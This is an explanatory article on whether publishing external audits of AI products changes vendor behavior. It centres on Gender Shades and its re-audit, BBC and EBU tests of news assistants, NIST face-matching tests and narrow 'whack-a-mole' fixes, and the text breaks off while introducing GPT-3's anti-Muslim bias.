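# Whether published external audits change AI vendor behavior

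## What an external audit is and how it could change a vendor

An external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test of the system, or of its vendor's practices, by people who do not work for the vendor. The vendor is the company that builds the system and sells or offers it. Academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms and government agencies all run such audits. Many publish the results and name the vendor, hoping it will fix the problems they found. It is unclear how often this works. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, lawyers, consultants and civil society groups, and concluded that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. For the academic audits, they often could not tell what, if anything, had changed.

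In one external audit, the BBC put news questions to four AI assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity) and published the results in February 2025. The BBC gave the assistants access to its website for the test, as Owen (2025) reported, and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists reviewed the answers and found significant issues in more than half of them. A few months later the BBC repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 21 other public broadcasters. Journalists in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context, and the separation of opinion from fact. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. On the BBC's own questions, the share had fallen from 51% to 37%. The BBC's second round was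 close to a re-audit, which repeats an earlier audit with the same method to see what changed.

The journalists conducted a black-box audit, in which they typed questions and read answers, seeing only what an ordinary customer could see. This is the weakest form of access to a trained model, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs it, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the particular system behaves. It is also easy to query a system repeatedly, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the audit a year later. Black-box access cannot reveal why the system fails or whether the company knew.

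*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of systems that the public encounters, most of them concerned with discrimination or with distortion, such as search results that favor some news outlets. Few of the auditors obtained the system's code. To collect outputs, some queried the system directly, while others wrote programs that impersonated users ("sock puppets") or hired real users to do the testing.

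### Who asks for the audit

Vendors commission some audits. They choose and pay the auditor, and usually negotiate what the auditor may examine and publish. The law requires other audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to obtain yearly audits of AI hiring tools, and Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. Some auditors work without the vendor's permission. The BBC, for example, did not need Google's agreement to ask Gemini a question and publish the answer.

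Researchers use the word "audit" in different ways. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the vendor, so an outside firm that the vendor pays counts as an internal auditor, even when a statute calls it "independent". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that, by convention in other industries, work by journalists and academics would not be called an audit at all. For the most capable general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI audit" for reviews with deep access to a company's non-public information. The BBC's test would not qualify, and neither would most current outside assessments, which according to the paper still rely on public information and public products.

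It matters who picks and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in environmental inspection, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. A legal mandate does not remove this conflict of interest if the vendor still hires the auditor. Auditors who work without the vendor's invitation avoid the conflict, but they have poor access and no legal protection.

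### What a vendor can do in response

The possible responses run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Silence: the vendor makes no public reply.
2. Dispute: the vendor contests the method or the findings.
3. Promise: the vendor announces that it will investigate or improve.
4. Narrow fix: the vendor repairs the cases the auditors tested, while similar cases still fail.
5. General fix: the repair also holds for cases the auditors never tried.
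6. Withdrawal: the vendor takes the product or feature out of service.
7. Lasting change of practice: the vendor changes how it builds, tests or sells, so that later products benefit too.

Steps four to seven are forms of remediation, meaning a change that removes or reduces the problem. The ranking is rough, because a vendor's public reply may not match its engineering work. A vendor that stays silent may have already fixed the fault, and only a re-audit would reveal it. The ranking is also rough because withdrawing a system stops the harm without requiring anyone to learn how to build it properly. Twitter's image cropper, a case in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), chose which part of a photo to show in the timeline. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed that it favored white faces. Twitter acknowledged the bias and began showing the full image in most previews, which was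 a good outcome for users but left the biased model unrepaired.

One vendor can also give several responses at once. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Google removed the summaries for two of the queries but also disputed the findings. A spokesperson said in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* that its clinicians had concluded that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". Slight rewordings such as "lft reference range" still produced a summary, a sign of a narrow fix. Hours later those summaries were gone too, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). An outsider cannot tell whether Google had extended a list of blocked phrases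 or made a deeper change. The first seems more likely, since the rewordings that stopped working were ones the press had just printed, and Google left the summaries in place for health searches in general.

Vendors can also respond by acting against the auditor, which falls outside the scale. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its ad delivery. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI served subpoenas on civil society watchdogs. Raji and colleagues, who collected these cases, note that vendors can also obstruct audits less openly, with a paywall, terms of service that forbid testing, or a product built so that it offers no clear place to test. Cutting off access does more damage than silence because it also prevents the re-audit that would show whether anything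 improved.

### How publication might work

If a vendor improves after an audit, publishing the audit could have caused the improvement in at least five ways, which lead to different predictions.

The simplest way an audit could change a vendor is by telling its engineers about a problem they did not know existed. Companies and governments test for the problems they think of. Until Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis products, the US standards agency NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular test of facial recognition vendors, according to Raji and colleagues. But if ignorance is the obstacle, a private email to the right team should work as well as a newspaper story.

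Audits that work by embarrassing a vendor depend on press coverage. Birhane and colleagues found that the most observable changes tended to follow academic audits that publicly called out their targets and that news outlets, activists and regulators then picked up. This is suggestive, but it comes from observing which audits had visible effects, without a controlled comparison. Audits that attract the press may be the ones that found the most glaring faults, which vendors might have fixed anyway.

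An audit can create competition between vendors only if it names more than one. The EBU found significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Figures like these give Google a reason to catch up and Perplexity something to advertise. They give the leading vendor less reason to improve, even if many of its answers still have significant issues.

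Buyers can also put pressure on vendors if they have the information. Brundage and colleagues argue that most businesses and public agencies cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves, and that credible audits would let them choose based on safety and let insurers and investors price the risk. Without audits, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. The argument concerns a system of audits that barely exists yet, and it applies much better to a vendor bidding for a hospital contract than to one offering the public a free chatbot.

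Finally, an audit can reach a regulator or a judge. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with contributing to lawsuits, congressional hearings and regulatory action. Here the audit only provides evidence, so vendors would probably change little until an authority with the power to compel them takes an interest.

None of these routes is certain to work. Food safety inspectors have published their results for years, and Raji and colleagues found one study in which mandatory disclosure improved businesses' compliance and others in which similar schemes did not.

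### What would count as evidence

To show that a published audit changed a vendor's behavior, researchers have to estimate what the vendor would have done without it, which nobody can observe. AI companies replace their models every few months, usually with better ones, so many error rates would fall even without an audit. A re-audit can show that something changed, but not why. To estimate the audit's effect, researchers usually compare the vendors it named with similar vendors it did not name.

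In a hypothetical case, auditors test two groups of vendors and record the share of wrong answers. They publish the results for one group by name and keep the other group's results private. A year later, they test both groups again.

| | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Named vendors | 30% | 12% |
| Unnamed vendors | 40% | 22% |

Error rates fell by 18 percentage points after publication for both the named vendors in the top row and the unnamed vendors. The estimated effect of publication is the difference between the two changes, (12 − 30) − (22 − 40), which is zero. Looking only at the top row could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the audit worked. The cause of the improvement reached both groups and may have been a better generation of models.

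The right-hand column is just as easy to misread. After the audit, the named vendors have an error rate of 12% and the unnamed ones 22%, but that 10-point gap existed before the audit, so it doesn't show that naming worked. In real studies, the bottom-left cell, which holds the unnamed vendors' starting error rate, is usually empty. Researchers call the vendors named in the first audit the targets, and they often add non-target vendors only at the re-audit, when they realize they need a comparison. By then it is too late to measure those vendors' baseline, or starting point.

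Even with all four cells filled, the table leaves the audit's effect open to dispute. The named vendors cut their errors by 60% and the unnamed ones by 45%, so a defender of the audit could still argue that it had an effect. The subtraction also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without publication. If the auditors picked vendors that were doing unusually badly, the table overstates the effect, because a bad result that is partly due to chance tends to improve on its own. The table understates the effect if the unnamed vendors also read the audit and fixed their own products in response.

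The BBC's result, a fall from 51% to 37%, is weaker evidence than it first appears. The first round had named all four vendors, so there is no comparison group. The second round used the free consumer versions of the assistants, and the project team had adapted the method for an international study. The improvement may well be real, but it is unknown how much of it the BBC caused.

Comparing different audits is even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The gap between this figure and the EBU's 45% is not evidence that quality fell, because the questions, the criteria and two of the four vendors were different.

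Because the evidence is thin, informed people hold five different views. Optimists think audits work, and that vendors improve their products when they are named and tested again. Skeptics reply that the fixes are narrow, and that vendors repair the cases on the test while similar ones keep failing. Others think vendors have to be forced to change, and that auditors get credit for changes brought about by laws, courts and large customers. A fourth group warns that an audit can serve the vendor, which gains a certificate to show critics and changes nothing. People with a background in computer security tend to argue that reporting privately first works better, provided the vendor faces a deadline after which the findings are published regardless.

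## The case that naming vendors and testing them again works

Optimists about audits rely heavily on Gender Shades because researchers later ran the same photographs through the same vendors' products and measured what had changed. In spring 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on anyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results in February 2018 and named the vendors. By August all three had released new versions that made far fewer of those mistakes. Two rivals that were not in the first audit were doing about as badly as the three had a year earlier.

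### What the auditors measured

Among other things, these products guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. A developer's software sends a photograph through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program use another's, and gets back a label. The task is easy to score because all three products allowed only two answers, though police do not look for suspects this way.

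In IJB-A, a benchmark (a standard set of test images) that NIST released in 2015, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could misclassify all of those women and still score above 95%. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have a high share of women, and people in the three African and three European countries tend to be near opposite ends of the range of skin color. A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale that doctors use to judge the risk of sunburn. The auditors called the three lightest types "lighter" and the three darkest "darker". Combined with gender, this gave four subgroups: darker-skinned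 women (21.3% of the faces), darker-skinned men (25.0%), lighter-skinned women (23.3%) and lighter-skinned men (30.3%).

For any subgroup S, the error rate is a simple fraction:

error(S) = faces in S with the wrong label ÷ faces in S with any label

The denominator leaves out faces that the product failed to detect. This favors the vendors, since failing to find a dark face in a photograph does not count against a product. This kind of failure prompted the project. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini had submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs, and several found no face in them.

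The products' overall error rates on the benchmark looked tolerable in 2017, at 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. No product erred on more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Two of the products got more than 46% of the women with the darkest skin wrong, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

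The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so a vendor could have blamed the errors on the photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and high-resolution and the parliament had members of every skin type. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

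### Private notice, then names in the newspaper

The auditors borrowed their order of disclosure from computer security, telling the vendors before the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three vendors their paper with the company names removed. The New York Times ran the story 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February, together with new results from IBM.

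Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, which they expanded in 2023, credit this design for much of what followed. Some earlier audits kept vendors anonymous, so the public had no company to press, and others named only one. Naming three at once put them in competition and made a better news story. The weeks of private notice gave engineers time to react before reporters called. Testing the API also helped, because other companies build apps on it and pass its mistakes on to their users. Raji and Buolamwini also say that nobody gave the benchmark to the public or to any company between the two audits. A vendor that has the test photographs can train its product on them and score well without getting better at anything else.

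That last safeguard was weaker than it sounds, because the first page of *Gender Shades* invites readers to download the benchmark. A vendor could also rebuild the set, since the portraits came from public websites and the paper gives enough detail. IBM ran its own replica of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini accept that the vendors may have tuned their products to these particular faces.

The release dates partly fit the story about rivalry. Raji and Buolamwini put IBM's new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft's 189 days after and Megvii's 190 days after. That puts IBM's release on 23 February, the day before the conference talk, and the other two on 26 and 27 June. IBM was also in the news on 27 June for a set of 36,000 faces balanced by ethnicity, gender and age, as Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018) reported. Three competitors acting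 on the same problem within two days looks like a race, but nobody retrains and ships a product overnight, so Microsoft's announcement can at most have affected when Megvii released its version.

Megvii said little in public, at least in English. On 27 June, Fortune (2018) reported that Megvii had not commented on whether it would improve its product. According to the auditors' dates, Megvii released the improved version that same day. It had the largest fall in errors on darker-skinned women among the three vendors.

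Microsoft was more open, explaining that its team had expanded its training and test data, collected new images with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier. It presented the work as an answer to "recent concerns" and linked to the Gender Shades project. It also had an advantage that few audited companies have, because one of the auditors had become a colleague by the time of the repair. Gebru did the audit as an outsider but had joined Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared. The paper lists an address for her in New York, where Microsoft also has the lab of Hanna Wallach, one of the researchers who advised the product team.

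IBM's account is the hardest to reconcile with the view that audits prompt vendors to act. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the new model had taken roughly eight to nine months and "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If that is right, IBM started work around May or June 2017, half a year before it received the notice, so the audit cannot have started the project. It may have affected the later stages, since Puri also said that IBM had set out to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including by testing on her benchmark. A company has reasons to say that it was already fixing an embarrassing fault, but IBM had a new model to show within ten weeks of the notice, which is easier to explain if much of the work was already done.

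### What had changed by August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini ran the photographs through the new versions on 21 August 2018. They added two non-target vendors: Amazon, which was selling Rekognition to police, and Kairos, a small face-recognition company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. In the table, the gap is the percentage-point difference between a product's worst and best subgroups.

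| Vendor | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 | 189 |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.71 | 66 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 | not notified |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.37 | not notified |

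The benchmark includes about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product went from misclassifying about 56 of them to misclassifying about 4, and IBM's went from about 94 to about 46. IBM was the first to release a new version and improved the least, which again suggests that it released something it already had.

The vendors made these gains without adding errors elsewhere, and overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement went to the people the products had served worst, while error on lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. Any better model would have produced a similar pattern, because the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, so the pattern does not prove that the vendors aimed at the problem the auditors had pointed out. Microsoft's description of what its engineers did is better evidence that the repair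 was deliberate.

IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. IBM's product returns a confidence score with each label. The figures differ because IBM counted only the faces with scores above 99%, while the auditors counted every label.

Counting only the answers above a confidence cut-off can make a product's error rate look much lower. Suppose a product labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong. It is more than 99% confident about 58 of them, and only 2 of its mistakes are in that group. Its error rate is 17% for all 100 women, but 3.4% if the other 42 are left out. The cut-off also removes some groups more than others. When Buolamwini and Gebru plotted IBM's confidence scores in 2017, those for lighter faces were close to 1, while those for darker-skinned women ranged from about 0.75 to 1.

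The auditors' figure is the right one for customers who use whatever label comes back, while IBM's would suit those who discard every uncertain answer, if IBM also said how many answers they would lose. IBM announced a nearly tenfold drop in errors, which matches a fall from 34.7% to 3.46%, but on the auditors' count the error rate roughly halved. Microsoft's claim that errors fell by up to 20 times for people with darker skin held up better, as the re-audit found a roughly fourteenfold drop for darker-skinned women.

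### What if Amazon and Kairos had been improving too?

Amazon and Kairos serve as the comparison group, but nobody tested them in 2017, so the conclusion depends on where they started.

The three target vendors' average error rate on darker-skinned women fell 22.5 points, from 30.0% in 2017 to 7.5% in August 2018. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% that month. The table below uses two guesses for their starting error rates.

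| Assumed error of Amazon and Kairos in 2017 | Their fall by August 2018 | Fall at the target vendors | Estimated effect of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 points | 22.5 points | 19.4 points |
| 45% | 18.1 points | 22.5 points | 4.4 points |

If the two unnamed vendors started level with the target vendors, they barely improved, and the audit looks very successful. If they started at 45%, they improved nearly as much as the target vendors, and most of the credit should go to whatever was improving the whole industry.

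The second guess, a starting error rate of 45%, is implausible. A product that errs that often on a question with two answers is close to guessing, and in 2017 the audited products did that badly only on the very darkest faces. The estimated effect would fall to zero only if Amazon and Kairos had started at 49.4%. The case for the audit is even stronger when improvement is measured as a share of each vendor's starting errors. The target vendors removed three quarters of their errors on average, and Amazon and Kairos could have matched that only if their starting error rate had been above 100%, which is impossible. So even without their 2017 scores, it is fairly safe to say that they improved less than the target vendors as a group. This may not hold for every pair of vendors, since Kairos would have improved by as many percentage points as IBM if it had started at 40%.

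Raji and Buolamwini say they can draw no conclusion about how fast the non-target vendors were improving, although they also write that the audit was much more effective at reducing disparities in the products it targeted. People often repeat a broader finding. Course slides from Penn HCI, for instance, tell students that the companies the researchers contacted improved and that "those uncontacted did not", though nobody knows whether the uncontacted companies improved.

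Even if it were certain that Amazon and Kairos improved less, the reason would remain unclear. Chance is unlikely to explain the target vendors' improvement, because the auditors chose Microsoft, IBM and Megvii for reasons such as market share and available features, not for bad scores. Kairos had read the first audit and responded to it, so the table may understate the audit's effect. Timing is a more serious problem. Vendors release new versions on their own schedules, so a test on a single day in August catches some just after a release and others just before one. Amazon says it released a significant set of improvements that November.

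The evidence that the audit led to changes is probably strongest for Microsoft, which improved a great deal, released its fix within months of the audit and said what it was responding to. At IBM, the audit may have done little more than speed up the release of a model already in development. Megvii improved the most, but there is little public record of why.

### Amazon's reply

Raji and Buolamwini's re-audit, published in January 2019, also named Amazon, which responded differently from the other three vendors and called the new research misleading. IBM had worked with Buolamwini in 2018, and Puri later described the relationship as "very fruitful", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019).

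In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, objected mainly that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition has a facial analysis function, which guesses attributes such as gender, and a separate facial recognition function, which matches one face against others and is the one police use. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, took Amazon's side on this in its *Note to Press* (2019) and complained that nearly all of the press had confused the two functions.

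Wood is right that analyzing a face is different from matching it to a person. Software that gets a woman's gender wrong will not necessarily misidentify her, so the 31% error rate on gender does not measure how often Rekognition would pick out the wrong suspect. But the finding is still true, and Amazon was also selling the analysis feature, which worked much worse for some people's faces than for others. The matching feature may also have had the problem, which later government tests found in many other companies' matching software.

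His other objections are more mixed. He complained that the auditors had not disclosed their confidence threshold, when Amazon advises police to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. The auditors did not apply a threshold, and a full account of the product would need results at several, as the IBM case shows. But Amazon's advice was about matching faces, and the audit was about labeling gender. He also said that the auditors had used an outdated version. This is true of almost any published audit, since months pass between the test and the paper. Amazon was also claiming to have improved the product since the test, which implies that the tested version had room for improvement.

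Amazon had run its own test on the newer version, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it classified gender. Wood gave no error rates, so a reader cannot compare this result with the 31%. The tests also grouped faces differently. Buolamwini and Gebru had sorted faces by skin type because skin color can vary widely within one ethnicity, and a test that sorts by ethnicity could miss a fault that affects mainly the darkest faces. Amazon also searched for parliamentarians' photographs among a million other faces and reported no false matches at 99% confidence. That is reassuring about false accusations at that setting, but it does not show what happens when a police department uses a lower one.

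Amazon may well have fixed the problem in November 2018, before this audit publicly named the company. If so, the fix would count against the claim that vendors improve because auditors name them. Settling the question would have required someone independent to run the same benchmark on the newer version.

### The halts to police sales in June 2020

People often credit Gender Shades with a much larger change than lower error rates. On 8 June 2020, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, and two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition (Access Now, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, 2020). Microsoft said soon afterwards that it would not sell facial recognition to police until there was a federal law. On the scale of responses, IBM's was a withdrawal and Amazon's a partial one, because organizations searching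 for trafficking victims could keep using Rekognition.

All of this happened within days in June 2020, at the height of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. By then 28 months had passed since the auditors named IBM and Microsoft, and almost a year and a half since they named Amazon. Throughout 2019 Amazon had defended its product and kept selling it to police. It is hard to believe that all three vendors would have stopped in the same week without the protests.

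The protests do not fully explain the vendors' response. They were about police violence, and the vendors could have responded with donations and statements. Someone must already have made police face recognition an issue. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces IBM's decision partly to Gender Shades for this reason. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited Buolamwini's research when he called for regulation of the technology, well before the protests. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling to police. In May 2019, Buolamwini asked a House committee for a moratorium on police use, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). When the protests began, the demand to halt police use was already public, and the vendors knew about it.

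But others were making that demand too. Buolamwini's testimony lists a civil rights coalition, the Congressional Black Caucus, Amazon employees and San Francisco, which had just banned the technology. The employees were protesting by October 2018, three months before the re-audit named Amazon. Many of these opponents objected to police surveillance itself and would have done so even if the products had worked equally well on everyone.

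The error rates also fit poorly with the idea that the audit drove the halts. By August 2018 Microsoft's product was nearly as accurate on darker-skinned women as on lighter-skinned men. If vendors had stopped because of inaccuracy on the audited task, Microsoft would have had the least reason to stop, but it did so anyway. The audit seems to have helped by giving campaigners a number that was hard to dismiss and by keeping the subject in the news for two years. This differs from the re-audit, where vendors responded to bad scores by improving them, and it also depended on an event that no auditor could have planned.

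The halts lasted beyond the summer in which they began. In May 2021 Amazon extended its halt "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to Engadget's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*, so it does not have to renew the halt publicly. Microsoft was still waiting for federal regulation then, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). Congress has still not passed the moratorium that some of its members proposed in 2020. In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using facial recognition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). The new version is broader and would require explicit permission from Congress for any federal biometric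 system, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026).

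## The case that vendors repair only what was tested

Between the two face-analysis audits, Microsoft eliminated more than 90% of its product's errors on darker-skinned women. A skeptic could still ask how the product performed on photographs, tasks and groups the auditors didn't test. A published audit tells the vendor which cases failed, and reporters and auditors are likely to check those cases again. The vendor can often pass that check by adding training examples similar to the tested cases, or by overriding the results of a single query. Fixing the underlying problem may require rebuilding the training data, and outsiders will never see most of the benefit. Google's health summaries fit this pattern, since at first they still appeared when queries were slightly reworded.

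A vendor can fit a repair to the audit without acting in bad faith. An engineer who hears that one search looks bad will work on that search and stop when it looks fine. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. To detect a repair that fits only the audit, an auditor has to change part of the test and run it again.

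### Searching for a chief executive

In July 2013 researchers collected Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 occupations and compared them with US employment statistics. The University of Washington announced in 2015 that women made up 11% of the people shown for "CEO", but 27% of actual chief executives. For nearly half of the occupations, the share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the actual share, and the images overstated the share of women among telemarketers (64% in the images, 50% in the workforce). The researchers also found that manipulated search results slightly shifted volunteers' estimates of how many women work in a job.

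Google's results for "CEO" later matched the statistics. Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), tested whether the improvement held for similar searches. They searched for ten occupations from the earlier study, with and without the words "United States", on Google, China's Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex. They kept the top 200 images from each search, more than 18,000 in all.

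The researchers first tried five automatic gender-detection products, including those of Microsoft and Megvii, to count the women in image search results. Only Amazon's Rekognition was accurate enough, and they still had to pay people to label the images for searches where it found few faces. By then, Microsoft and Megvii had repaired their products, which had done well on official portraits of parliamentarians but still performed poorly on the messier photographs that a search engine returns.

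For each search, Feng and Shah compared the true shares of women and men in the occupation, T, with their shares among the first k images, P:

skew = average over k of [T(women) × log(T(women) ÷ P(women)) + T(men) × log(T(men) ÷ P(men))]

A skew of zero means the images match the statistics at every depth. The first few images affect the skew most because they are included at every value of k. For an occupation that is 27% female, a list with 7.5% women throughout would have a skew of about 0.17, using natural logarithms.

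On Google, "CEO" with "United States" added had a skew of 0.172. The largest skew was 0.189, for software developers, and the smallest was 0.04, for engineers. The formula does not show which gender is overrepresented, but Google and Bing both showed almost only men for "CEO United States" and only men for "CEO UK". Adding the country changed the share of women on all four main engines, most visibly in the first 50 images, and even spelling out "chief executive officer" made a difference.

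Shah told the University of Washington that the search engines' approach was "whack-a-mole", with companies fixing one problem at a time. The experiment does not establish this, though it may be true of Google. Nobody measured "CEO United States" in 2013, so the results for that longer search may also have improved, but by less. The 2015 study tested only Google, yet the added words also changed the results on the other three engines, which had less reason to patch anything in response to the study.

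Part of the effect may come from the search terms. "CEO" probably brings up many stock photographs, while "CEO United States" may bring up the actual heads of large companies, who are mostly men. Getty Images launched a collection of pictures of working women in 2014, so Google's results for "CEO" could have improved without any repair by Google.

A wider repair was possible. Feng and Shah wrote an algorithm that reorders images to follow employment statistics, and it cut the skew for "CEO United States" from 0.172 to 0.021. But it needs the true share of women in every occupation and a gender label for every image, which is much more work than adjusting one famous search.

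### Gender repaired, age not

The face-analysis vendors offer a cleaner comparison, because their products perform several tasks and Gender Shades and its re-audit covered only one. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. Earlier audits had publicly named Microsoft and Amazon for errors in classifying gender, but nobody had audited Clarifai. The researchers used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four subgroups defined by skin type and gender. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each product's best and worst subgroups.

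| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age, within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Finding the face in the photograph | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on the task auditors had named them for, but gaps of about 29 points on the age task. On both tasks they did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that outsiders publicly test.

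The gender results also count against the most cynical version of this view. The photographs were new, so Microsoft's improvement was not limited to the 1,270 parliamentarians in the original test. Amazon's small gap is the first independent sign that its product had improved since the August 2018 test, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came before or after the re-audit named Amazon.

The age results are less damning than they look. Age is harder to guess than gender. Microsoft got it right for only 74% of the photographs and Amazon for 58%, and lower accuracy leaves more room for a gap between subgroups. The subgroups also differed in average age, which was 32 for lighter-skinned women and 37 for darker-skinned women. Nobody had measured this gap in 2017, so it may already have been shrinking. Still, Clarifai had a much smaller gap on age with about the same overall accuracy as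 Amazon, so a 29-point gap was not inevitable.

### Matching faces is a different task

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (December 2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published the first large NIST test of how face-matching software, the kind that police use, performs on different demographic groups. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Each algorithm gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A reported match between photographs of two different people is a false match, which in a police search can lead to a wrongful accusation.

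With the same threshold for everyone, false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, so the training data may have been part of the cause.

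Grother and colleagues objected, as Amazon had, that people were citing studies of gender classification as evidence about face recognition. Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists. A gender classifier does not do this, so a vendor can repair its classifier without changing its matching software. The NIST results, published 22 months after Gender Shades, showed that large differences remained on the task that matters most to someone the police are looking for. They do not show that vendors had neglected this task, because there was no earlier NIST measurement to compare them with. Some developers' search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches, so the problem could be solved.

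NIST still runs these tests and publishes a table of the differences in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that in the ten best systems, the false-match rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. The best system produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, although figures for such small groups are noisy.

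Grother's *Face Recognition*, a NIST talk from June 2026, gives a more typical comparison. For men aged 20 to 35, one recent algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Eastern Europe and about 1 in 1,550 pairs from West Africa. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that in practice the difference between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5. If that is right, the difference is much smaller in use than in the test, but the figure comes from a vendor.

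### Violent stories about Muslims

Vendors of language models can also repair a model's response to one word and miss related words. OpenAI's GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) found in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* that its continuations were often violent when the text mentioned Muslims. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that about 65% of continuations were violent after the opening "Two Muslims walked into a". The next highest rate was 15%, for Christians.

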